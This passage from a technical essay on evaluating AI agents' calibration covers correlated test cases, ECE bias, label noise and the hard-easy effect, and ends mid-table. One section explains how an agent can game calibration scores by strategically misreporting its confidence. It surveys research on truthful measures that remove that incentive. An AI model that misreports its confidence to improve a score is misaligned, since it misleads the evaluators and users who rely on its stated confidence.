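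An evaluator needs some repetition to judge individual probabilities. But related cases carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Test sets contain many related cases, such as translations of one question, prompts built from one template, and steps of one agent run that share an outcome.

### What 1,000 related cases are worth

Suppose n test cases come in families of m, such as ten rewordings of each question. Score a case 1 if the agent is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of that score. The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same family. Cases in different families are independent. A family has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of its total score is

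$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Adding up the n/m families and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate of the accuracy.

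With 1,000 cases in 100 families of ten and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the cases provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. If an agent assigns 75% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right, its measured gap is 5 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the cases as independent would calculate that the gap is 3.5 standard errors and conclude that the agent is overconfident. Accounting for the correlation, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors, and a calibrated agent would show a gap at least that large about 7% of the time by chance.

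Adding 1,000 cases raises the effective sample size much more if they come from new families than if they enlarge existing ones. Starting from 100 families of ten, doubling the number of families raises the effective size from 270 to 541, while doubling the size of each family raises it only to 299.

When families differ in size, the cases provide less information than the average size suggests, because large families contain more correlated pairs. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives the standard correction, which replaces the average size m with the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. If half of the 100 families have two members and half have eighteen, the average is still ten, but the corrected m is 16.4, and the 1,000 cases provide only as much information as 178 independent ones.

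Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on three tests of language models by comparing standard errors that allow for families with ones that don't:

| Test | What the related questions share | Ratio of standard errors | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in different languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 1.10 | 1.2 |

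DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and RACE-H has about three. MGSM has ten versions of each problem, and its design effect implies a correlation of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 in the example.

The correlation can also be negligible. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Prompts there almost never repeat, and allowing for correlation within a prompt changed the variance by less than 0.1% in nearly every comparison. But even a tiny correlation matters when the families are huge. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, an exam with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation within a subject was 0.001, which still gives a design effect of 1.88. For one pair of models, the correlation was 0.036 and the design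 effect was 31.5, because the difference between the two models came mainly from a few subjects.

The right correlation depends on the measure. *Resolution Diagnostics* used the correlation of the difference between two models' scores, because anything that makes a question hard for both models cancels out when the scores are subtracted. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 prompts five times each, and the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. That reduction suits comparisons between prompts, but it would be in the wrong direction for comparing the models with each other, because answering the same prompts makes that comparison more precise.

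Calibration measures use the calibration error of each case, which is the outcome minus the confidence. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of the cases in some families and 50% in others, and reports those rates as its confidence. Its outcomes are correlated within families, but its calibration errors aren't, because its confidence already accounts for what the cases in a family have in common. An agent with the same outcomes that reports 70% confidence on every case has calibration errors exactly as correlated as its outcomes (ρ is about 0.19 if the two kinds of family are equally common). Verifying calibration therefore takes fewer test cases for an agent that recognises which families are hard.

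All these formulas work best with many families. In simulated tests with related questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model with a term for the families produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

### Ten thousand attempts worth about two

Repeated attempts at one problem also form a family, and its size is limited only by the budget. The effective size of a family is

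$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

which approaches 1/ρ as m grows and never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.3, a hundred attempts are worth 3.26 independent ones and ten thousand are worth 3.33.

Bay and Yearick call this limit the correlation ceiling, which is separate from their ceiling on majority voting. In their records with 10,000 attempts per problem, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at one problem gave about as much information about a model's average accuracy as two attempts at different problems.

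The correlation is so high because problems differ in difficulty. The thousandth attempt at one problem adds little to an estimate of how good a model is at maths, since the main uncertainty is how hard the other problems are. For any given problem, though, the attempts are nearly independent. In another record, Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions and found that a problem's success rate barely changed between them, with a correlation of 0.0007. Ten thousand attempts at a problem therefore measure its success rate to within about one percentage point. Gao and colleagues show that this kind of knowledge about a single case cannot be obtained without repeats.

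Noonan points out more generally that a dataset has no single effective sample size. In one collection of documents, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for setting a cutoff at the median score, and about 621 for setting one at the 95th percentile.

An evaluator who wants to estimate average accuracy should therefore use the available attempts on new problems. With ρ = 0.5, making 1,000 attempts as ten at each of 100 problems gives an estimate only as precise as one attempt at each of 182 problems. If the number of problems is fixed, a few extra attempts at each do help. Miller shows that when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per problem cut the variance by a third compared with one attempt, and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

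Repeated judgements by a language model can be even more alike. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models decide whether proposed answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgements. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez computed the correlation separately for right and wrong answers, so it measures how consistently a model misjudges the same items, not how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. Most of a model's error was therefore shared across its repeated judgements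 rather than independent noise. Neither larger models nor models that reason by default had noticeably lower correlations.

A unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence when a model's repeated judgements are correlated. If a model misjudges 20% of items on average and its judgements are independent, the chance that all ten judgements of an item are wrong is one in ten million. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about 12% under the statistical model Zhang and Martinez use.

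Repeated judgements can badly mislead an evaluator who has no labels. A classic method estimates a judge's error rates from how often its repeated judgements agree, much as Liu and colleagues do with groups of forecasters. Like theirs, it assumes that errors are independent, so it estimates near-perfect accuracy when the judgements are nearly unanimous. The method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true rate.

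Zhang and Martinez fix much of this by adding the correlation to the model as an unknown. Estimating it requires, in general, at least five judgements per item and a judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the new intervals contained the true rate of wrong acceptances 90% of the time. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, however, the method still estimated the total error rate at about 6% when it was 25%. Labelling a tenth of the items was much more effective for estimating the share of right answers. Where the judge was better than chance, the labels reduced the average error in that estimate from 12 percentage points to 3.

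### Copies can make a calibrated agent look bad

Related cases widen the error bars on every measure. They can also shift ECE itself. Suppose a test set contains 90 copies of one question, and an agent gives the same answer to all of them with a confidence of 90%. The confidence is right, in that the agent gets nine in ten questions like this one correct. If this answer is correct, the measured accuracy is 100% and the gap is 0.1. If it is wrong, the accuracy is zero and the gap is 0.9. The average gap is

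$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18,$$

although the agent is calibrated. With 90 unrelated questions, the average gap would be about 0.025.

The cause is the absolute value in the formula for ECE. Accuracy minus confidence averages zero here, as it should, but ECE drops the sign before averaging, so positive and negative differences can't cancel. The Brier score is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and its expected value is 0.09, the same as for unrelated questions. Copies make the Brier score noisier without changing its expected value.

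Copies can also make an overconfident agent look better calibrated than it is. If the agent is 90% confident but its true success rate on questions like this one is 70%, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Yet there is a 70% chance that the copied answer is right, and the measured gap is then only 10 percentage points.

People who build test sets have to decide how to handle copies. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) describes the options for a search engine competition whose text collection contained many near-identical passages. The organisers could leave the passages in, reduce each cluster to one passage beforehand, merge the duplicates in each engine's results, or have people judge one passage and copy its label to the rest of the cluster. Merging duplicates leaves some result lists with fewer than 100 entries, and copying labels can turn one human judgement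 into a very large number of labels.

Removing cases also wastes information when they are similar but not identical. The 100 families of ten with ρ = 0.3 carry about as much information as 270 independent cases, and keeping one case from each family would leave only 100.

An evaluator can instead keep every case and give each family the same total weight, but this changes what the result means. Suppose users ask one common question 90 times and ten rare questions once each, and an agent succeeds 90% of the time on the common question and 60% on the rare ones. Its success rate is 87% per request, which describes what users experience, but 63% when each question counts equally, which describes how well the agent handles different questions. Noonan warns of this difference for any dataset in which family size is related to the outcome. Removing or down-weighting the 90 copies gives the wrong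 answer for users if the copies reflect real demand, but so does keeping them at full weight if they are an accident of how someone assembled the test.

Resampling whole families corrects the uncertainty estimate without changing the original average. The evaluator draws families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recomputes the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. Bay and Yearick resampled whole problems this way to get intervals for their correlations. The method fails on the example with 90 copies because there is only one family to draw, so every resample would give the same gap and the apparent uncertainty would be zero.

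Calibration measures also need a clear definition of one case. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a safety test that Anthropic reported for its Claude 2 model. Of 328 prompts, four led to a response that the test rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, and the report didn't say how many of them were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number is between 4 and 20. We therefore can't tell from the published count of prompts whether 99% confidence that a *response* is harmless would be overconfident or underconfident.

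### Errors that cancel between scenarios

Pooling cases that are too different can hide miscalibration. Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence on two equally common types of task and succeeds on 60% of one type and 80% of the other. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero across the pooled tasks, but its confidence is off by 10 percentage points for each type. A user who accepts only answers with confidence above 75% would reject all of them, including the half that come from the type with an 80% success rate.

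Calibration within groups is the stricter condition

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=p,\ \text{group}=g)=p$$

for every confidence p and every group g. The agent meets it if it reports 60% on the first type and 80% on the second. This correction lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20, while ECE stays at zero, so an evaluator who looked only at ECE would see no benefit.

*Clustered Calibration* (2025) found something similar. It learns groups from the data and uses them to recalibrate a classifier's probabilities. Compared with the best of several standard methods that ignore groups, it improved the Brier score in 34 of 36 configurations, but the changes in ECE were mixed, and ECE got about 5% worse on average. The paper attributes this to a flaw in ECE. The example above partly supports that view, but ECE could also rise if a method really made the pooled probabilities less calibrated,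 and the Brier score alone can't rule that out.

Someone has to choose the groups, and finer groups aren't always better. With 1,000 cases, ten groups and ten levels of confidence, each combination has ten cases on average. A 70% success rate in a combination of that size has a standard error of 14 percentage points, or more if the ten cases are related. The finest groups contain one case each, which leads back to the theorem of Gao and colleagues.

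An agent cannot be calibrated on every possible subset of its answers. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that some subset always correlates strongly with the outcomes. For instance, among answers given with 70% confidence, those that turned out right have a success rate of 100%. A fair test therefore uses only groups that one could have defined before knowing the outcomes.

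If the agent can't recognise the groups, sorting the cases by group can make a sound agent look miscalibrated, as may happen in the hard-easy effect. Assessments of the agent should therefore use groups that it can recognise. A user who can tell the two types of task apart should still correct the figure to 60% or 80%, so the user should rely on the groups they can recognise when deciding how far to trust the agent.

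### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

So far the order of the cases has not mattered. It matters when an agent learns each outcome before the next case, because the agent can then use that feedback to become calibrated without any insight into the events.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, compare two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. The other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

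The second forecaster needs to know that it rains half the time, but Foster and Vohra (1998) prove in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. For any sequence of events, a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies in the long run.

The randomness is essential. Suppose that, after each forecast, it rains if the stated probability was below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so that every fixed rule for forecasting fails.

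One method that uses randomness works roughly by tracking, for each forecast on a grid such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, whether rain has followed it too often or too rarely. Rain can't follow a forecast of 0% too rarely or a forecast of 100% too often. So either some value on the grid is currently accurate, or rain has been too frequent after one value and too rare after the next one up. In the first case, the forecaster uses the accurate value. In the second, the forecaster picks between the two neighbouring values at random, with odds that make the expected errors cancel whether it rains or not.

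A forecaster can do all of this without knowing any meteorology, so Foster and Hart argue that expertise should be tested with the Brier score rather than the calibration score. The Brier score also rewards resolution, and a forecaster needs knowledge to sort the days into groups with different chances of rain.

A forecaster can become calibrated while keeping an expert's sorting of days by how likely rain is. Suppose it rains on 70% of the days when an expert forecasts a 90% chance of rain, and on 10% of the days when the expert forecasts 20%. A second forecaster can see each forecast and then state how often it has rained so far when the expert gave that forecast. In the long run this gives 70% and 10%, which keeps the expert's sorting and removes the calibration error. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, find that calibration is still guaranteed when any other bounded proper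 score replaces the Brier score, but beating the expert isn't always, because one forecaster can sort the days better than another under one score and worse under a different one.

All these methods require the outcomes of earlier cases, so an agent that never learns any outcomes can't use these methods. If such an agent is well calibrated over a long and varied sequence, something other than these methods must explain its calibration.

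### When misreporting improves the score

Feedback also lets an agent hide past errors. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, events come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens. An honest forecaster who knows this says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the coin will probably not land heads exactly 50 times, so the forecaster's measured ECE averages about 0.013.

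A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the toss. If it lands heads, the forecaster says 50% again for the second event, which is certain not to happen. If it lands tails, the forecaster says 50% for the third event, which is certain to happen. Every block then has two forecasts of 50%, and exactly one of those two events occurs.

| | Honest | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Average ECE over 100 blocks | 0.013 | 0 |
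| Brier score | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The strategic forecaster looks perfectly calibrated because it deliberately gets a third of its forecasts wrong. The Brier score penalizes each of those forecasts separately, so the errors show up in the score.

An agent can gain by misreporting its confidence even if it gives all its answers at once. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) that, under all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every confidence with the average of all of them never increases the measured error and often reduces it. The agent can do this without seeing any outcomes. If developers train or select an agent on such a measure, it has a reason to give every answer the same confidence, which then no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

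They call a measure truthful if an agent minimises its expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is truthful but doesn't measure calibration alone. Their alternative is the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It splits the T answers at a cutoff q, adds up the differences between confidence and outcome on each side, squares the two sums and averages the result over all cutoffs between 0 and 1:

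$$\text{ATB}=\operatorname*{average}_{q}\ \frac{1}{T^2}\left[\Bigl(\sum_{c_i<q}(c_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\ge q}(c_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right].$$

To see why it is truthful, let p_i be the true probability in case i. If the outcomes are independent, the expected squared sum in one bin is

$$\Bigl(\sum (c_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2+\sum p_i(1-p_i).$$

Honest reports make the first term zero. The second term, summed over both bins, is the same however the agent distributes its answers between them, so misreporting can't reduce it. The usual squared version of binned ECE divides by the number of answers in each bin. This makes the second term smaller when the agent uses fewer bins, which rewards it for giving similar confidences to all its answers.

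The proof requires independent outcomes, but copies of a question are all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly. For the 90 copies of a question with a 90% chance of being right, an honest agent has an expected ATB of 0.09. If the agent instead reports 80% for half of the copies and 100% for the other half, cutoffs between those values put the copies in different bins, and its expected ATB falls to 0.082. An evaluator who wants honest reports should therefore remove exact copies before using ATB.

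For sequences, Haghtalab and colleagues proposed calculating the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the cases and averaging over all subsets. A forecaster then doesn't know which past errors will count, so it gains little by offsetting them. They prove that honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the best possible score. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) found two other incentives to misreport that random subsets don't remove, in a measure designed to protect decision makers. One comes from the measure's sudden jumps and largely disappears if the probabilities are slightly random, but the other, an incentive to exaggerate one's uncertainty, remains.

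Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure for sequences can be perfectly truthful if it goes to zero for calibrated forecasters and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. They illustrate this with 50 fair coin tosses followed by 50 events that are certain to happen. If all 50 tosses come up tails, an honest forecaster's record looks badly miscalibrated, but a forecaster who keeps saying 50% for the remaining events ends up with a perfect record, because half of the 100 events happened. A measure that ignores the order of the cases therefore gives the better score to the forecaster who misreported.

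The chance of 50 tails in a row is about one in 10¹⁵, so this hardly matters in practice. Gokul and colleagues also construct a measure under which the advantage of misreporting shrinks almost exponentially with the number of cases. The measure is the smooth calibration error, excluding the part that sampling noise could explain, plus a small multiple of the Brier score.

Even the Brier score gives the right incentive only to an agent that cares about its average score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who wants to top a ranking can do better by gambling when the questions are related. Suppose 100 questions about politics all resolve "yes" if one candidate wins an election and "no" if the other does, and the race is even. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, while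 a gambler who says 100% on every question gets either 0 or 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is worse, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time because the 100 questions effectively count as one. If the questions were spread evenly over ten unrelated elections, the gamble would succeed only about 5% of the time.

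## How does noise distort calibration measures?

Even with unrelated test cases, a label for every answer and an agent that reports honestly, an evaluator can measure the wrong calibration error. With few cases, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. The agent's stated confidence may also vary from one occasion to the next, and some labels may be wrong. (Noise in the agent's own value estimates is a separate matter, which the agent has to allow for when it computes its confidence.)

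### Twenty answers are too few

Suppose a calibrated agent gives 20 unrelated answers, each with 70% confidence. On average it gets 14 right, but any one set will usually have a little more or less than that, and ECE counts a gap between accuracy and confidence in either direction as an error. Over many sets of 20, the average gap is 0.08, although the true gap is zero. With 200 answers it is 0.026, and with 2,000 it is 0.008.

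Sorting 200 answers into ten bins gives ten such gaps. Averaging them doesn't remove the problem, because no gap can be negative. Using more bins makes it worse, because each bin then holds fewer answers. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, prove that with correct labels this bias is never negative and is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of bins}}{\text{number of answers}}}.$$

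The bias is largest for well-calibrated agents. The table shows three agents that each give 20 answers and have a true success rate of 70%.

| Stated confidence | True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.089 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.201 |

The measure barely separates the calibrated agent from the one that is overconfident by 5 percentage points. The third agent's measured gap has almost no bias, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a 20-point gap.

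An evaluator can account for noise by simulating the ECE that a calibrated agent would get with the same confidences. Each simulation draws random outcomes, treating an answer at 0.7 confidence as right with probability 0.7, and computes the ECE. If the agent's real ECE falls well inside the range from thousands of simulations, it gives no reason to doubt the agent's calibration.

To estimate the size of the calibration error, the evaluator can square each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, then subtract the part due to chance. If a share a of the n answers in a bin is right, that part is about a(1 − a)/(n − 1). The estimate is sometimes negative, but it is no longer too high on average.

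### How many labels does a calibration claim need?

Wang derives a formula for the error in a binned ECE. Let ε be the agent's error rate, m the number of labels, and L the fastest rate at which the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes. With B bins of equal width, and leaving out constant factors, the error is at most about

$$\frac{L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon B}{m}}.$$

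The first term is the amount by which the gap can vary within a bin, and the second is due to chance. More bins shrink the first and enlarge the second. The terms are equal when B is (L²m/ε)^{1/3}, and each is then

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If a model gets 15% of the 14,042 questions on the MMLU exam wrong and L = 1, the best number of bins is about 45 and each term is 0.022. Wang calls this the verification floor and recommends treating smaller differences in ECE as ties. The floor is 0.084 for a subject with 250 questions. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it is 0.136 if the model gets half of them wrong. Accuracy is much easier to measure, and two standard errors of the accuracy on the whole MMLU exam come to only 0.006. Wang's conclusion that most accuracy rankings on single MMLU subjects are noise is therefore too strong, because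 it relies on the calibration floor to judge differences in accuracy.

The figure of 0.022 assumes that the questions are unrelated, the labels are correct and the gap is a smooth function of confidence. L is also hard to know. Wang's estimates for three models on MMLU were 1.4, 2.0 and 2.5, with wide margins of error. An agent that states only a few round numbers avoids the first term, because each number can have its own bin.

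Wang also says that no estimator can beat this rate, but the two published proofs don't establish it. One compares possible worlds that all have the same ECE, so it can't show that ECE is hard to estimate. The other has a scaling mistake, and correcting it gives a lower bound of only √(ε/m), which is 0.003 here. A limit close to Wang's is still plausible, because Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny proved a similar one for a related problem in 1999. The 0.022 figure is a reasonable guide to the error of a well-chosen binned ECE, but it hasn't been proven to be the minimum.

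Wang says that better models are harder to audit because the floor falls more slowly than the error rate. When the error rate on MMLU drops from 15% to 5%, the floor only drops from 0.022 to 0.015. With L = 1, an evaluator needs 8/ε² labels to bring the floor down to half the error rate ε. That is about 360 labels at an error rate of 15%, 3,200 at 5% and 80,000 at 1%.

Evaluators can often measure calibration more accurately by choosing which answers to label. Much of the difficulty comes from the absolute value in ECE, which can be dropped wherever the evaluator already knows the direction of the gap. Wang proposes using half the labels to find out whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence, and the other half to measure the gap where the direction is clear. According to Wang, this reduces the error to about √(ε/m). If so, about 310 chosen labels would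 measure ECE as accurately as 14,042 random ones.

The proof assumes the gap is close to zero only in a narrow range of confidence. But limiting how fast the gap can change doesn't prevent it from staying near zero everywhere, so the result is doubtful for an agent that is almost calibrated. The three models in Wang's experiment had ECEs between 0.12 and 0.26, and 2,000 chosen labels were enough to estimate these ECEs with an error below 0.01.

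Choosing which answers to label can also reduce noise at rarely used confidence levels. Suppose an agent gives 90% of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the rest 0.6. Among 400 random answers, about 40 have a confidence of 0.6, and the standard error of their success rate is 8 percentage points. If the evaluator instead labels 200 answers at each level, the standard error at 0.6 falls to 3.5 points, while the standard error at 0.95 rises only from 1.1 to 1.5. To get the overall ECE, the evaluator weights the gap at 0.6 by 0.1 and the gap at 0.95 by 0.9.

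### Noise in the agent's reports

Now suppose the evaluator has unlimited labels, and the agent's stated confidence is noisy. Half of the agent's answers warrant a confidence of 0.6 and half warrant 0.8, but the agent randomly adds or subtracts 0.1 before stating its confidence.

| Reported confidence | Warranted confidence | Share of answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 25% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 or 0.8, equally often | 50% | 70% |
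| 0.9 | 0.8 | 25% | 80% |

The agent looks overconfident when its reports are high and underconfident when they are low, and its ECE is 0.05. Yet it does not tend to exaggerate, since its reports average 0.8 when an answer warrants 0.8. Its reports of 0.9 are the ones where the noise was positive, just as the highest of ten noisy estimates is usually too high.

The miscalibration is real for a user who sees a single report, since answers reported at 0.9 are right only 80% of the time. Shrinking each report toward the agent's average confidence of 0.7 corrects this. The warranted values and the noise both have a variance of 0.01, so the shrinkage factor is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. Halving each report's distance from 0.7 turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.5 into 0.6, which makes the agent perfectly calibrated. Lowering every report instead would make the agent underconfident on average, because its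 average confidence already equals its success rate of 70%.

The evaluator can find this factor without labels by having the agent report its confidence in the same answers twice, with fresh noise each time. The correlation between the two sets of reports is also 0.5. Averaging several reports reduces the noise. With four reports per answer, the factor rises to 0.8, so the averages need much less shrinkage.

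Repetition still doesn't reveal shared error, and the value to shrink toward depends on the overall success rate, which the evaluator normally gets from labels.

### How much does a language model's confidence vary?

An experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) comes close to measuring the same confidence twice. A model answered questions and rated its confidence, then rated the same answers again when they appeared in the prompt. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. If both runs were equally noisy and the stable part of the ratings were calibrated, a rating 20 percentage points above the model's average would justify confidence only about 13 points above that average.

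Other studies change the wording of the request. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet two nearly identical instructions for stating a confidence between 0 and 1. On 100 questions, the resulting scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 99 trivia questions and then estimated the probability that each answer was true. The researchers asked about the same answers again, once in different words and once for the probability that each answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The estimates changed by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the model and the wording.

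These changes matter if a user acts on a threshold. If the user accepted answers at 0.8 or above, rewording the request would have changed the decision on four to nine of the 99 answers. DeepSeek was run at a setting that makes its output nearly repeatable, so most of its change probably came from the wording. That setting was not available for Sonnet, so its changes also include ordinary variation between runs.

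Stated confidence seems to be less stable in smaller models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that it was sensitive to the prompt, but less so in larger models. Ghosh and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters. The models' choice to answer rather than pass had a rank correlation of −0.07 with their numerical confidence and 0.25 with their verbal labels. Noise only partly explains these results, because the numbers were nearly all high, which left little variation to correlate with anything, and because choosing whether to answer is a different task from stating a probability.

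A large bias can persist through this variation. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. All five models were still overconfident when the researchers phrased the request quite differently, and in four of them the result moved by less than 10 points. Averaging over many wordings would therefore have given a more stable confidence estimate that was still far too high.

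### Does the hard–easy effect show that people are irrational?

People look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and psychologists have long debated how much of this hard–easy effect is due to noise. As Dorst reports in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random errors in people's reports can make them look miscalibrated even if their underlying opinions are calibrated overall. Others, including Brenner (2000), objected. When Budescu, Wallsten and Au tested the idea in 1997, the results suggested that reporting errors alone could not explain the miscalibration found in experiments.

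Dorst's own argument doesn't depend on reporting errors. It is that calibration studies compare people's confidence with the share of their answers that are right, while irrational overconfidence means having more confidence than the evidence warrants. Someone who learned geography from an outdated textbook may be wrong about many cities without being irrational.

Miscalibration can still be evidence of irrationality. Suppose Calvin holds 50 opinions with 80% confidence, and we at first consider every whole percentage from 60% to 99% equally likely to be the average confidence his evidence warrants. There is then a 37.5% chance that the warranted average is below 75%. If we learn that 70% of the opinions are true, that chance rises to 78%. But if we also know that the test was trickier than Calvin could have expected, so that even warranted confidence would be 10 points too high, the same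 result lowers the chance to 22%.

Dorst argues that the overall score on a test often provides this kind of knowledge. In one simulation, a perfect judge knows the exact chance of being right on each question and reports it. On tests where the judge got 60% of the answers right, its average confidence was 72.7%, and on tests where it got 90% right, the average was 77%. A low score comes partly from harder questions, which the judge recognises, and partly from bad luck, which it can't foresee. Sorting tests by score therefore produces a hard–easy effect even for a perfect judge.

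To compare this with real people, Dorst asked 200 US residents 20 questions each about which of two large American cities had the larger population. Dorst called a question hard if fewer than 75% of the answers to it were right.

| Questions | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

The perfect judge reproduced part of this pattern, but people's accuracy rose less steeply with their confidence than the judge's did. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points to the judge's reports brought the model close to the data. But the simulation treated the questions as unrelated, and only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had a score of 51.5% or lower. People scored 45.2% on the hard questions. Dorst therefore let the evidence on a whole test be more or less misleading than it seemed. This version fitted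 well with half as much noise, but Dorst warns readers to discount it because he chose it after seeing the data.

A model this flexible can explain away a lot of overconfidence as bad luck. People's knowledge of cities may have misled them, but they might also have been able to tell that it was patchy. Dorst also acknowledges that the argument has philosophical premises. If the same evidence can warrant different levels of confidence, or if a rational person can be unsure what their evidence warrants, it is unclear whether calibration is evidence of rationality. In an earlier dispute, Kahneman and Tversky took the simpler view that people's probability judgments should be calibrated.

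Dorst extends the argument to a result that many psychologists consider stronger evidence of overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Amazon, the range often misses about half the time. Giving such a range amounts to making two claims, each with 95% confidence: that the quantity is above the low end, and that it is below the high end. In Dorst's simulations of hard tests, at most 75% of claims held with that confidence are true. If each of the two claims is false a quarter of the time, the range misses half the time, because the quantity can't be both below the range and above it.

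The cause matters less to someone who has to rely on the agent. If answers given at 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, that person should correct the number whether or not the agent was rational, and Dorst agrees that calibration scores show how to do better in future. An evaluator who sorts questions by how often the agent got them right should compare the result with that of a simulated calibrated agent whose questions were sorted the same way.

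### When the labels are wrong

Suppose someone flips 10% of the labels at random. A calibrated agent with a confidence of 0.9 then appears to be right in a share

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

of cases. The 8-point gap stays however many labels the evaluator collects. At a confidence of 0.5 there is no gap, so wrong labels make the most confident answers look worst.

Meyer and colleagues found mistakes of this kind when they checked every answer that their program had marked wrong. The program had rejected "Hazell" where the reference answer was "James Hazell", and one reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight. Correcting the mistakes raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. They didn't check the answers marked right, so the corrections could only raise accuracy. In a separate test,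 an automatic judge marked 20 biographical claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and they overturned 15 of those verdicts.

If the evaluator knows how often the labels are wrong, the correction is easy. Let a be the probability that an annotator marks a wrong answer as right, and b the probability that the annotator marks a right answer as right. Then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share}-a}{b-a}.$$

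With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, an observed accuracy of 0.82 is corrected to (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. Hanada and Futami apply this correction in each bin to get a noise-corrected ECE. Like the correction for forecasts scored against an unreliable substitute, it amplifies chance errors. In this example, dividing by 0.8 makes them 1.25 times as large.

Usually, however, nobody knows a and b. In an example from Hanada and Futami, an agent's confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the single annotator says "right" with probability 0.35 + 0.3 × confidence. The table includes two of their cases, with error rates of 10% and 20%, and two more that fit the same observations.

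| Annotator's error rate | True success rate at confidence 0.9 | ECE |
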